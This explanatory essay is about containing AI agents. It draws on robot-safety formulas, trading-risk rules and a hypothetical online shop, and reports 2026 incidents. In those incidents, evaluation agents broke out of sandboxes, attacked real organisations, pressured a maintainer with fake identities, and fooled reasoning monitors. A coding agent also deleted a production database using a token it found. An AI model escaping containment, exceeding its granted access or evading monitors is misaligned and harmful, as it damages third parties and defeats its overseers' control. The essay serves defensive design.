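A list of addresses can also understate what the agent can reach. Suppose the shop's warehouse ships goods whenever it receives an order by e-mail. An agent that can e-mail any address can then have goods shipped, although nobody gave it access to the warehouse. The developer has to check what the service at the other end of each permitted connection will do on request. In this case, the developer can prevent the shipments by letting the agent reply only to customers on file.

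### Agents that reached real systems in 2026

All four disclosures concern cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model's task is to break into a practice system. They show what agents do when told to attack something, so they are weak evidence of how often an office agent would do the same.

Anthropic intended its evaluations to have no internet connection, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, left the connection open, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude models gained access to the systems of three organisations. At one, they reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another case, malicious software that a model had published ran on 15 real systems and gave the model access to a security company's infrastructure. None of the organisations had contacted Anthropic, which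 found the incidents in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 past runs.

That review missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic did not find until August and reported in a later assessment. The boundary had been missing for months without anyone noticing. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe.

Anthropic made matters worse by telling the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access. This boundary did not exist, and the models used the description as a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. The equivalent in a robot cell would be posting a sign that says the arm can't reach workers without fitting the stops that limit its movement.

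Meta's case seems to have the same cause. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet". The model exploited a weakness in another company's service. According to eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*, Irregular informed Meta of the incident and may have noticed it first. Meta had not named the affected company or disclosed whether any data was exposed, the article adds. Meta promised a full retrospective, according to Osmonbekov (2026), *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, but until it appears, this is the least detailed of the four accounts.

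The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, virtual machines kept the agents out of the institute's other systems, but no comparable boundary separated them from the outside world. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour.

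OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a different case, in which the boundary existed and the company had tested it. The agents worked in sandboxes without internet access, but they could use an internal server that supplied software packages and had its own internet connection for downloads. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the server and used them to get out. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. At Hugging Face, they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

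One of OpenAI's teams had seen disallowed internet access in late May, but the people who handled a server outage in early July did not know what it meant. They rebuilt the server and let the evaluations resume, and by 8 July agents had found another way out. An alert about unusual use of credentials started the investigation on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after the first unintended connection.

### Configuration errors and the search for openings

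Much of this suggests that the failures were ordinary configuration errors. Irregular told Reuters that the Meta incident was the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed and involved no sandbox escape, The News reported. The security company Sophos blamed miscommunication and misconfiguration for the Anthropic cases. Checking the connection before the first run would have prevented both companies' incidents. AISI could have applied the narrower network rules it already used in its other evaluations.

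The number of companies involved also makes the problem look more varied than it is, because one supplier's mistake can lead several companies to disclose incidents. ComplexDiscovery points out that Irregular operated the test environments in the Anthropic and Meta cases and in a separate incident with OpenAI models.

However, the same configuration error is more dangerous with an agent than with a robot. If an integrator forgets a mechanical stop, nothing happens unless the program sends the arm past the place where the stop should be, and many programs never will. An agent that cannot finish its task may try one route after another, which makes it more likely to find the gap. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model that could not reach its practice target examined roughly 9,000 others on the internet. Break-ins were still rare, occurring in six of the 141,006 runs in the July review, or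 about one in 23,500, although the rate among runs with an open connection may have been much higher.

A robot's maximum space stays fixed until somebody fits a longer tool or a larger workpiece, whereas an agent's reach grows with each password it finds. OpenAI's agents found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, and within two days they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers there. They also left messages for one another, so the others could use a route that one of them had discovered. A single password in a customer's e-mail can therefore make a developer's inventory of what an agent can reach out of date.

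Agents seem to push harder against a limit when they can't do their job within it. OpenAI's evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the Hugging Face incident. AISI likewise found that some of its prompts had wrongly led agents to believe that the task had no solution within its scope, although some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed. A robot that reaches its limit before finishing its task just stops, and the integrator sees that the cell is too small, whereas an agent may look for a way around the limit.

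Anthropic has partly moved away from the view that configuration was to blame. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the model had mostly done what it was told. A later assessment found that the models had been too ready to dismiss evidence that the internet was real, and reckless in pursuing the task. Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have happened had the intended isolation been in place. Both findings can be true, just as a missing stop and a badly written program can contribute to the same robot accident.

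The published measurements cover the models' behaviour more than the strength of the boundaries. OpenAI found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure in the same evaluation can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. In Anthropic's simulation of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts real behaviour.

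A second model that reads the first one's reasoning is not a fully reliable limit either. Anthropic tested such monitors on its incidents, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. A firewall can block a connection regardless of the agent's reasoning. Anthropic now requires outside testers of its unreleased models to use sandboxes without internet access by default, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, and it blocks outgoing traffic from its own computing clusters unless someone has permitted it. AISI will also require a justification for every decision to grant internet access.

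The configuration view falls short in the case of OpenAI's package server, because OpenAI did not know about the flaws and no checklist would have named them. In hindsight, the server still seems a poor choice for a boundary, since it had its own internet connection and was shared by agents that were supposed to work separately. OpenAI's new network controls are meant to stop an agent from getting out by compromising a single service. Deployers can apply the same idea by assuming that the agent may take control of any service it can contact, and then checking what that service could reach.

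The comparison with a robot's restricted space therefore holds where the agent has no path to something, such as a backup on a disconnected disk. The comparison is weaker where the agent can reach a complicated service, because the limit depends on that service having no flaws the agent can find. The shop's agent has four permitted addresses and no command line, so careful configuration probably deals with most of the risk. It would deal with much less of the risk from an agent that writes and runs its own code for hours on a difficult problem.

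The shop should also give its agent a tool for passing requests that fall outside its limits to a member of staff. If the agent is instructed to resolve every message but can no longer delete records, it cannot comply when a customer demands erasure, and it might treat blanking out the customer's contact details as a solution. The tool takes little effort to add and makes that workaround less likely.

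## Limiting how fast the agent can act

Limits on reach don't restrict how fast the agent can act within them. The online shop's agent can refund only the original card, up to the price of the order, but it could still issue hundreds of wrong refunds before anyone noticed. Robot engineers face a similar problem in cells without fences, where people can walk up to a moving arm. One solution is speed and separation monitoring, which slows or stops the arm early enough that it is at rest before a person can reach it. A formula defines how early that must be, and part of it also applies to software.

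### The protective separation distance

A sensor measures the gap between a person and the robot's moving parts. The safety function compares this gap with a minimum, called the protective separation distance, and stops the arm if the gap is smaller. The formula for the minimum, from the ISO/TS 15066 specification on shared workspaces, has six terms, which Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021) set out in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*:

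*S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr*

The first three terms are the distances the person and the arm can travel before the arm stops. When a person comes too close, the arm travels *Sr* at full speed during the reaction time, while the sensor, the controller and the brakes respond. It then travels *Ss* during the stopping time, as it brakes to a standstill. The person may walk towards the arm throughout both periods, covering *Sh*. The gap at the start must be at least *Sh + Sr + Ss* to keep the two from meeting while the arm is moving.

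The other terms allow for errors in measuring the gap. *C* is how far a hand or arm can reach into the sensing field before the sensor detects it. *Zd* is the uncertainty about the person's position, and *Zr* is the uncertainty about the robot's.

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards an arm moving at 1.0 metre per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop. If the arm brakes at a constant rate, its average speed while braking is half its starting speed.

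| Term | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| *Sh*, the person's approach | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| *Sr*, the arm's travel before braking | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| *Ss*, the arm's travel while braking | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 | 0.15 |
| *C*, intrusion before detection | depends on the sensor | 0.20 |
| *Zd*, uncertainty about the person | depends on the sensor | 0.05 |
| *Zr*, uncertainty about the robot | depends on the robot | 0.01 |
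| *S*, protective separation distance | sum | 1.15 |

The walking speed is a conventional value. A system that cannot measure how fast people move has to assume 1.6 metres per second when they are more than half a metre away and 2.0 when they are closer (Bricher and Müller, 2025, *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*). For a light curtain, *C* depends on *d*, the size of the smallest object the curtain can detect. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the rule *C* = 8 × (*d* − 14), in millimetres, so the 0.20 metres in the example would suit a curtain that can detect objects as small as 39 mm across. The allowance for *Zr* is generous, since *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* gives 0.1 mm as the typical uncertainty about a robot's position.

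More than half of the 1.15 metres comes from the person's walking. The robot can't slow the person down, but a slower arm stops sooner, which leaves the person less time to walk towards it. With the same brakes, halving the arm's speed reduces the required distance to about 0.75 metres, and doubling the speed raises it to 2.18 metres. A controller can therefore let someone come closer by slowing the arm early enough, and stop it only if they keep coming.

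The result also holds only while the machine performs as it did when engineers measured it. In *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues work through a case in which the required distance starts at 1.90 metres. It rises to 2.86 metres after the brakes weaken, the reaction time grows by 60 milliseconds and the sensors become less accurate. Most of the increase comes from the brakes. A person standing 2 metres away would seem safe by the original figure but be 0.86 metres too close.

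### Live sensing in place of worst-case values

Many cells use a fixed distance calculated for a person walking straight at the arm. The specification also lets a controller recalculate the distance continuously from measured speeds. If the person in the example stands still, *Sh* becomes zero and the distance falls to 0.51 metres, but the controller can't rely on this because the person may start to walk. Walter, Bexten and colleagues (2022) point out in *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* that measuring speed can even make the distance longer. A worker's hand can briefly move faster than 2 metres per second, and the formula then gives the distance needed if the whole body were approaching at that speed.

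In a recent experiment, Bricher and Müller used a depth camera and neural networks to locate a person's body parts, and set the robot arm's speed according to how close they were. This shortened the cycle of a screwdriving task by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment. The experiment was small, and they describe the system as an uncertified feasibility study. Live sensing can replace the assumption about where the person is, but they note that the calculation must still use the longest time the system could take to react.

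Camera data can also help set the size of the protective field, the area in which a person's presence stops the arm, without controlling the robot. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, recorded where people walked around two working factory cells over several shifts, then replayed these movements against several possible field sizes. A larger field lets the arm move faster, but people who are only passing by stop it more often. In one cell the best compromise cut the separation distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres, and productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells.

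The camera only informed a proposal that a safety engineer had to approve, so a camera error could make the proposal worse but couldn't disable a safeguard. Bajrami and colleagues contrast their result with a laboratory controller that continuously resized its safety zones and cut task time by up to 60.8% compared with fixed zones. That controller received the person's position under ideal conditions, which factories don't offer. The two companies were also reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed acceptance testing, because any change requires a new risk assessment.

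A learned monitor has also worked on a live production line. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran an unfenced robot for just over five hours while a neural network checked laser-scanner data for obstacles. The robot slowed or paused when workers came to load parts, and it made 108 motors. The run was much too short to show how often such a network would miss a person.

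### Effects before a halt

For the shop, the corresponding question is how many refunds the agent will issue between its first mistake and the moment it stops:

*effects before a halt = rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop) + effects already queued*

The time to detect runs from the first wrong refund until an alarm reaches someone. The time to decide is how long that person takes to decide to stop the agent. The time to stop is how long the halt takes, for example by revoking the agent's payment key. Queued effects are refunds that the payment service has already accepted and will pay even after the agent stops, much like the distance a robot arm travels after its brakes engage.

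Suppose the agent gets stuck in a loop and issues 5 refunds a second. The alarm takes 20 seconds to go off, the employee takes 60 seconds to decide, revoking the key takes 5 seconds, and 5 refunds are in the queue. The agent then issues 5 × 85 + 5 = 430 refunds. At the shop's average refund of €40, that comes to €17,200.

The shop can also work out a speed limit from the loss it is willing to accept. A loss of €1,000 is 25 refunds. Five of these are in the queue, which leaves 20 for the 85 seconds, or about 14 a minute. Such a limit would rarely delay refunds at a small shop. But after the three-day mail failure imagined in the risk assessment, clearing 2,000 legitimate refunds would take nearly two and a half hours.

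The shop could set a higher limit if a program revoked the key as soon as the alarm sounded. Without the 60 seconds for a decision, it could allow 48 refunds a minute for the same loss. But false alarms would then stop the agent too, much as passers-by stop a robot with a large protective field.

The way a program counts refunds also affects the possible loss. A counter that allows 14 refunds in each clock minute would let the agent issue all 14 in the first second. The 85 seconds can also overlap three clock minutes, which would allow 42 refunds plus the 5 in the queue, for a loss of €1,880. Spacing the refunds at least 4.3 seconds apart avoids this. The counter has to count refunds rather than tool calls, because one call may contain a whole batch. It should also include refunds from every copy of the agent and run in the payment service or another program that the agent can't alter.

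The detection time is the least certain number in the calculation. The UK AI Security Institute took three days to notice its test agents' attacks. If the shop's agent went wrong at six in the evening and nobody looked until eight the next morning, a limit of 14 a minute would allow 11,760 refunds, provided the shop had that many orders to refund. The shop also needs a limit on the total, such as a halt after 25 refunds until an employee has checked them. This holds the loss to about €1,000 even if nobody notices for a week, as long as the total includes refunds in the queue. Unlike a speed limit, though, it requires an employee's attention even in normal use, because someone has to check every batch of 25. A busy shop might apply so strict a total only at night and on weekends.

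### Knight Capital and the market access rule

Stock traders have more experience with this problem than AI developers do. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its automated order router. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying most of the findings. The router ran fixed code without AI, which shows that a fast program can do great harm even when it can't look for loopholes.

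Knight had written new code for a trading programme that began that day. A technician failed to copy it to one of eight servers, and nobody checked. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched the function on. The function originally stopped sending orders once it had filled a customer's request, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter that made it stop and did not retest the function. When the market opened, the server kept sending orders for requests it had already filled.

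The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million a minute.

In terms of the formula, the main delay was the time to decide, which was far too long. Senior staff saw unusually large positions building up when the market opened. Before the opening, an internal system had also sent 97 e-mails about the error, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, the technology team tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there as well and increased the rate. The SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

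Knight had limits, but they were in the wrong places. Most of its checks examined orders before they reached the router, but the router itself created the excess. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no program stopped trading when the account exceeded it. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, so at the average pace the account would have passed its limit within a second. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits, and its figures became late and inaccurate when trading was heavy, so the high speed also delayed detection.

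A rule against this already existed. The market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires brokers to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. They must also reject orders that appear to be duplicates or that exceed suitable limits on price or size, singly or "over a short period of time". Brokers must have direct and exclusive control over the financial controls and review all their controls at least once a year. Knight's staff had reviewed its controls and concluded that they complied, but in that review they never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

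The rule suggests that the shop should put its limit at the last point before money leaves. A check on incoming mail would miss an agent that answers one complaint with 50 refunds, but a program that compares outgoing refunds with incoming complaints would catch it.

Preset limits need maintenance too. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, lists common failings in *Market Access Rule*. Some firms raise a limit temporarily and don't make sure it is lowered again. Others rely on several separate controls and never look at the total. The shop could easily make the first mistake by allowing 100 refunds a minute to clear a backlog and then forgetting to change the limit back. Its potential loss in the 85 seconds would rise from €1,000 to nearly €5,900.

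### A database deleted in one call

Speed limits help only when the harm consists of many small effects. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes reservation software for car rental firms. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds. The agent was the programming tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. In an unrelated file, it found an access token that PocketOS had created for managing web addresses. It used this token to delete the volume that held the live data, with a single call to Railway, the company's cloud provider.

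Abdelwahab of Railway reproduces the command in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and agrees with Crane that the agent found the token on the user's machine and wasn't told to delete a database. Crane writes that every Railway token carried full authority, but Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds and says that this one had the broadest access because the setup process did not make the choice obvious. Crane also published a "confession" in which the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A model's later explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it, but nobody disputes that the agent sent the command.

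When Crane wrote, about 30 hours after the deletion, PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, and rental firms had no booking records for customers arriving to collect cars. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reported. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site.

This disaster would count as one effect under the formula, so a limit of one deletion a day would have allowed it. A slower robot arm stops in a shorter distance, but slowing the agent would not have made the deletion smaller.

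Time and rate carry over from robots to agents, since a program outside the agent can measure and limit both, but distance does not. A laser scanner detects a person who is still more than a metre away, so the arm can stop before it hurts anyone. The shop's alarm usually sounds only after a wrong refund. The formula therefore limits how much harm the agent does but does not prevent the first wrong action, even one as serious as deleting a database.

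An agent may give some warning before it does harm. The PocketOS agent looked for a token in a file unrelated to its task, and a monitor could treat such a search as a sign of danger. Such monitoring is worth doing, but its signal is much less reliable than a scanner's, because coding agents open unfamiliar files all day and many harmful calls have no unusual step before them. The monitor would also have to act by itself within seconds, since an employee who needed a minute to decide would have been too late for PocketOS.

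### Delays between decision and harm

If no sensor can show harm approaching, the deployer can postpone the point at which an effect becomes permanent. The delay then has to satisfy a condition much like the robot's:

*delay > time to detect + time to decide + time to cancel*

Railway already had such a delay. When someone deleted a volume through its website, the company kept the data for 48 hours, but deletion calls from programs took effect immediately. Another customer had lost a volume through the same kind of call on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that the 48 hours applied only to deletions made on the website. A delay protects data only if it covers every way of deleting it, and an agent will often use the one meant for programs. Railway extended the delay to calls from programs after the PocketOS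 incident, as it announced in *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026).

Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, so a 48-hour delay would have been ample. But if an agent deletes something at four on a Friday afternoon and the staff return at nine on Monday, 65 hours have passed. A shop that closes at weekends needs a delay of at least three days, or someone who receives alarms on Saturday. The warning must also reach a person. Railway e-mails a link for restoring the volume, and the shop should have such messages sent to an inbox its agent cannot read.

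These delays can inconvenience users. One Railway user could not replace a service because the deleted volume still counted towards the storage allowance, and was told in *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments* that users cannot force the deletion themselves. An override would have helped, but an agent holding the user's token could have used it too. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, another user, meirelon, saw deleted volumes still on the list, assumed that the deletions had failed, and kept repeating them. An agent could easily make the same mistake, so the system's reply should state that the deletion is scheduled and when it will happen.

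Staged release limits how much of the system a change can affect at first. If the shop's agent has to email 2,000 customers about a recall, the mail server could release 20 messages, wait an hour, and then send the rest if nobody has complained. A mistake would reach 20 people instead of 2,000, but an urgent warning would arrive an hour late for almost everyone. Railway's website has a related feature that holds changes to a project until the user has seen and confirmed the full list. This feature did not apply to the PocketOS agent because the agent called the older programming interface directly.

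A staged rollout reveals a fault only if the faulty part runs during the rollout. Knight installed its new code on a few servers at a time from 27 July, but the trading programme that used the code did not start until 1 August, so the earlier stages could hardly have revealed the missing copy. Similarly, if the shop tries a new prompt on a twentieth of its mail, the trial is informative only if that mail includes some refund requests.

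A holding period delays an action's effect until a set time has passed or someone has approved it. American brokers use what FINRA calls soft blocks, which hold an order that exceeds a limit until an employee releases it and records the reason. A hard block rejects the order outright. The shop could hold every refund for a day so that its accountant could cancel wrong ones before the money left. Honest customers would wait a day longer, and the accountant would have to review the held refunds every day.

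Delaying an effect can also delay the discovery of a mistake. A deleted database becomes unavailable at once, so people notice while Railway still has the data. But nobody outside the shop can see or object to a refund or e-mail that is being held, and a customer is unlikely to complain about an undeserved refund even after it arrives. In these cases, the delay helps only if a person or a separate program checks the held items before the shop releases them. Where possible, the shop should therefore make the effect visible immediately and keep it reversible. For example, if the agent marks an order as cancelled, the shop could notify the customer straight away while the warehouse keeps the goods reserved for two days.

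## Choosing how people and the agent share the work

Speed limits and delays suit an agent that works by itself. But many robot jobs need a person next to the moving arm to teach it a path, steer it or work on the same part. The robot standards handle this with operating modes, each with its own conditions. Agents have rough equivalents, and the most common is a prompt that asks a person to approve an action. Several studies from 2026 measured how people answer such prompts, and the results were mostly poor.

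### Manual mode and the enabling device

In automatic mode, the robot runs its task program with all its safeguards active. A programmer teaching the arm where to weld often has to stand beside it with the power on. The robot then runs in manual mode, where some safeguards may be inactive, so other conditions have to protect the programmer.

One condition is low speed. OSHA gives a maximum of 250 mm per second for any part of the application. At that speed, an arm travels 125 mm in the half second a startled person might need to react, compared with 500 mm at one metre per second.

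The programmer must also hold an enabling device, a three-position switch often built into the portable control unit. The robot can move only while the switch is in its middle position. A frightened person may let go or squeeze hard, so either action stops the robot and any connected equipment that could hurt the programmer. In one accident on OSHA's list, a robot moved unexpectedly during programming and struck a worker. OSHA names the lack of an enabling device as a possible cause.

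Manual mode also requires a single point of control, meaning that while one station commands the robot, no other station can start it or override the command. OSHA describes an accident in which a maintenance worker was servicing a robot when a colleague accidentally tripped a power switch, and the arm struck the worker's hand. OSHA mainly attributes the accident to the power not being locked off, but it also shows why a person within reach of the arm needs sole control of it.

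### Hand guiding and limited contact

Two other modes let people work close to a robot during normal production. In hand-guided control, the robot moves only while a worker steers it and presses a hold-to-run control. In OSHA's example of loading a truck, the robot carries a heavy box and the worker decides where it goes.

Power and force limiting allows the robot to touch people as long as the contact is too weak to injure them. The limits in ISO/TS 15066 depend on the body region. If the robot pins a body part, the specification allows a force of 140 newtons (about the weight of 14 kilograms) on a hand, 220 on a thigh and 65 on the face. Pressure has separate limits because a narrow edge hurts more than a flat surface at the same force.

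In pinning, also called quasi-static contact, the force builds up slowly and stays constant once the robot has stopped, as *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* describes. In transient contact, the body part can move away and the force lasts less than half a second. People tolerate short blows better, so the transient limits are at least twice as high, according to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. The doubling does not apply to the skull and face, and OSHA advises integrators to prevent any contact with the face, temples and throat.

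Zanella and colleagues show how a force limit becomes a speed limit. They model the collision as two masses with a spring between them, which represents the soft tissue. At speed *v*, the collision puts an energy of ½*μv*² into the spring. A spring of stiffness *k* can absorb *F*²/2*k* before the force exceeds the limit *F*. Setting the two equal gives the highest permitted speed:

*v = F / √(μk)*, with *μ = mᵣmₕ / (mᵣ + mₕ)*

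Here *mᵣ* is the robot's effective mass at the point of contact and *mₕ* is the effective mass of the body part. Suppose *mᵣ* is 5 kg. The specification models a hand as 0.6 kg with a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre. If the hand is free to move, *μ* is 0.54 kg and the force limit is 280 newtons, so the arm may move at up to 1.4 metres per second. If the hand is lying on a table, it can't move away from the arm, so *μ* rises to the full 5 kg. The force limit also falls to 140 newtons, and the permitted speed drops to 0.23 metres per second.

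Even after the calculation, OSHA wants the integrator to measure force and pressure for each expected contact and compare them with the limits. Bricher and Müller took these measurements for their screwdriving robot ten times at each of five speeds. When the arm moved towards the worker, force determined the permitted speed, but for downward movements that could squeeze a hand, pressure mattered as well.

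### Three ways of running the shop's agent

| Robot mode | What it demands | Nearest way of running an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Manual mode | Low speed, a held enabling device and one control station | A person approves each action before the agent takes it |
| Hand-guided control | A person steers every movement | The agent makes suggestions and a person carries them out |
| Power and force limiting | Contact too weak to injure | The agent acts freely, and caps limit the size of its effects |

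With step-by-step approval in the online shop, an employee would see each refund before the agent makes it and click to allow it. If the agent only made suggestions, it would draft the refund, and the employee would enter it in the payment service under their own login. This is safer in one respect, because the agent needs no payment key. With capped effects, the agent would pay small refunds by itself.

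The comparison with hand guiding is limited because the roles are reversed. The worker at the truck decides where the box goes and the robot supplies the strength, whereas in the shop the agent decides which refund to make and the employee authorizes the payment. An employee who copies forty drafts in a row may repeat the agent's mistake without noticing. Hand guiding would be a better match if the employee chose the order and the amount and the agent only filled in the form.

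The shop can copy part of the single point of control. If its developer tests a new prompt on the live mailbox, customers' mail could start refunds during the test, so the agent runtime should hold all incoming mail until the developer has finished. But the runtime can only control who starts a job. Every sender is still a possible second control station, because a deceptive e-mail can influence the agent once it reads the text. A robot can ignore its other control panels, but no runtime setting fully prevents this influence.

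### Caps on the size of effects

A cap on the size of each effect is the closest equivalent to a force limit. Halting the agent after 25 unchecked refunds limits the shop's loss to €1,000 only if those refunds average the usual €40. A fault or an attacker might cause the agent to refund the most expensive orders in full. If the shop's most expensive product costs €900, 25 refunds of it would total €22,500.

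| Limits in force | Worst loss |
|---|---|
| 25 refunds, each up to the price of the order | €22,500 before the halt |
| 25 refunds of at most €100 each | €2,500 before the halt |
| The same, with at most €1,000 in any 24 hours | €1,000 a day |

With all three limits, the worst daily loss from refunds is €1,000. If nobody looks at the refunds, the agent can lose another €1,000 the next day, but the halt stops it at a total of €2,500. Staff handle refunds above €100 themselves.

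These figures depend on how the payment service applies the caps. It has to reject any refund that would take the total above €1,000. If it stopped the agent only after the total passed the cap, the loss could reach almost €1,100. Like the limit per minute, the €1,000 cap has to cover any 24-hour period. If it reset at midnight, the shop could lose €2,000 around that time. The €100 cap should apply to each order rather than each refund, or the agent could refund a €300 order in three parts.

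None of this limits the harm the agent can do with its other tools. For example, it could change the address on an order and send a €900 parcel to a thief. The shop could cap the number of address changes per day, but it would also have to hold expensive parcels until the customer confirmed the new address.

### How people answer approval prompts

Having a person approve every action may seem the most cautious of the three arrangements. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). This figure alone is little evidence that they approve carelessly, since most commands are harmless and deserve approval.

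Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who thought they were taking part in an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at stake, so they were probably less careful than developers on a live system. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it was making an automatic alternative the default. But neither point easily explains why the testers refused less often as the prompts accumulated. One would expect this decline if approval becomes a habit.

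People make better decisions when a permission prompt tells them what will happen. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is supposed to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions lead it to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and it then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so a prompt that shows only the next step looks harmless.

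In one experiment, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions using four kinds of prompt. With a short description of the action, they approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the call reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log reduced it to 32.5%. The best prompt also stated the combined consequence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. Participants still approved 24.2% of the unsafe requests with it, and its advantage over the prompt with the full log could be due to chance.

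Better prompts also take longer to answer. The median decision took 16 seconds with the short description and 33 seconds with the stated consequence. At the slower pace, an employee who handled 200 requests a day would spend nearly two hours on them. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, which probably kept the participants more alert than they would be in a job where almost every request is safe.

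Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied everyday tasks instead of programming. 113 people who did not work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach. They did far better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because they saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language.

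Another group in Yan's study set standing rules before the day began. For each of four categories, such as spending money, they chose whether the assistant was allowed to act, had to ask, or must never act. This group blocked only about 40% of the overreach, though the size of the difference is less certain because Yan recruited some of them separately, without random assignment. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision until the assistant asks, and people tend to say yes then. This group chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and, when asked, approved two thirds of the actions that overstepped.

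Many experienced users stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in over 40%. These experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.

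Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring the agent. This may be partly right, but the most common reason people gave for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Most of these interruptions seem to be about getting the work done, so they are weak evidence that a user would catch a dangerous command in time. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

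### Automatic approval

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Anthropic's alternative, in which a second AI model decides whether an action may go ahead. Reading files and editing files inside the project need no check, since users can review and undo the edits. Other actions, such as shell commands, go through a fast filter that only allows or blocks them. If the filter blocks an action, the model checks it again, this time reasoning before it decides.

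The model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one might lead it to a bad decision. It also does not receive the content the agent has read, because an attacker may have planted instructions there.

In an early evaluation, the full check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" some work as permission to overwrite the project's history.

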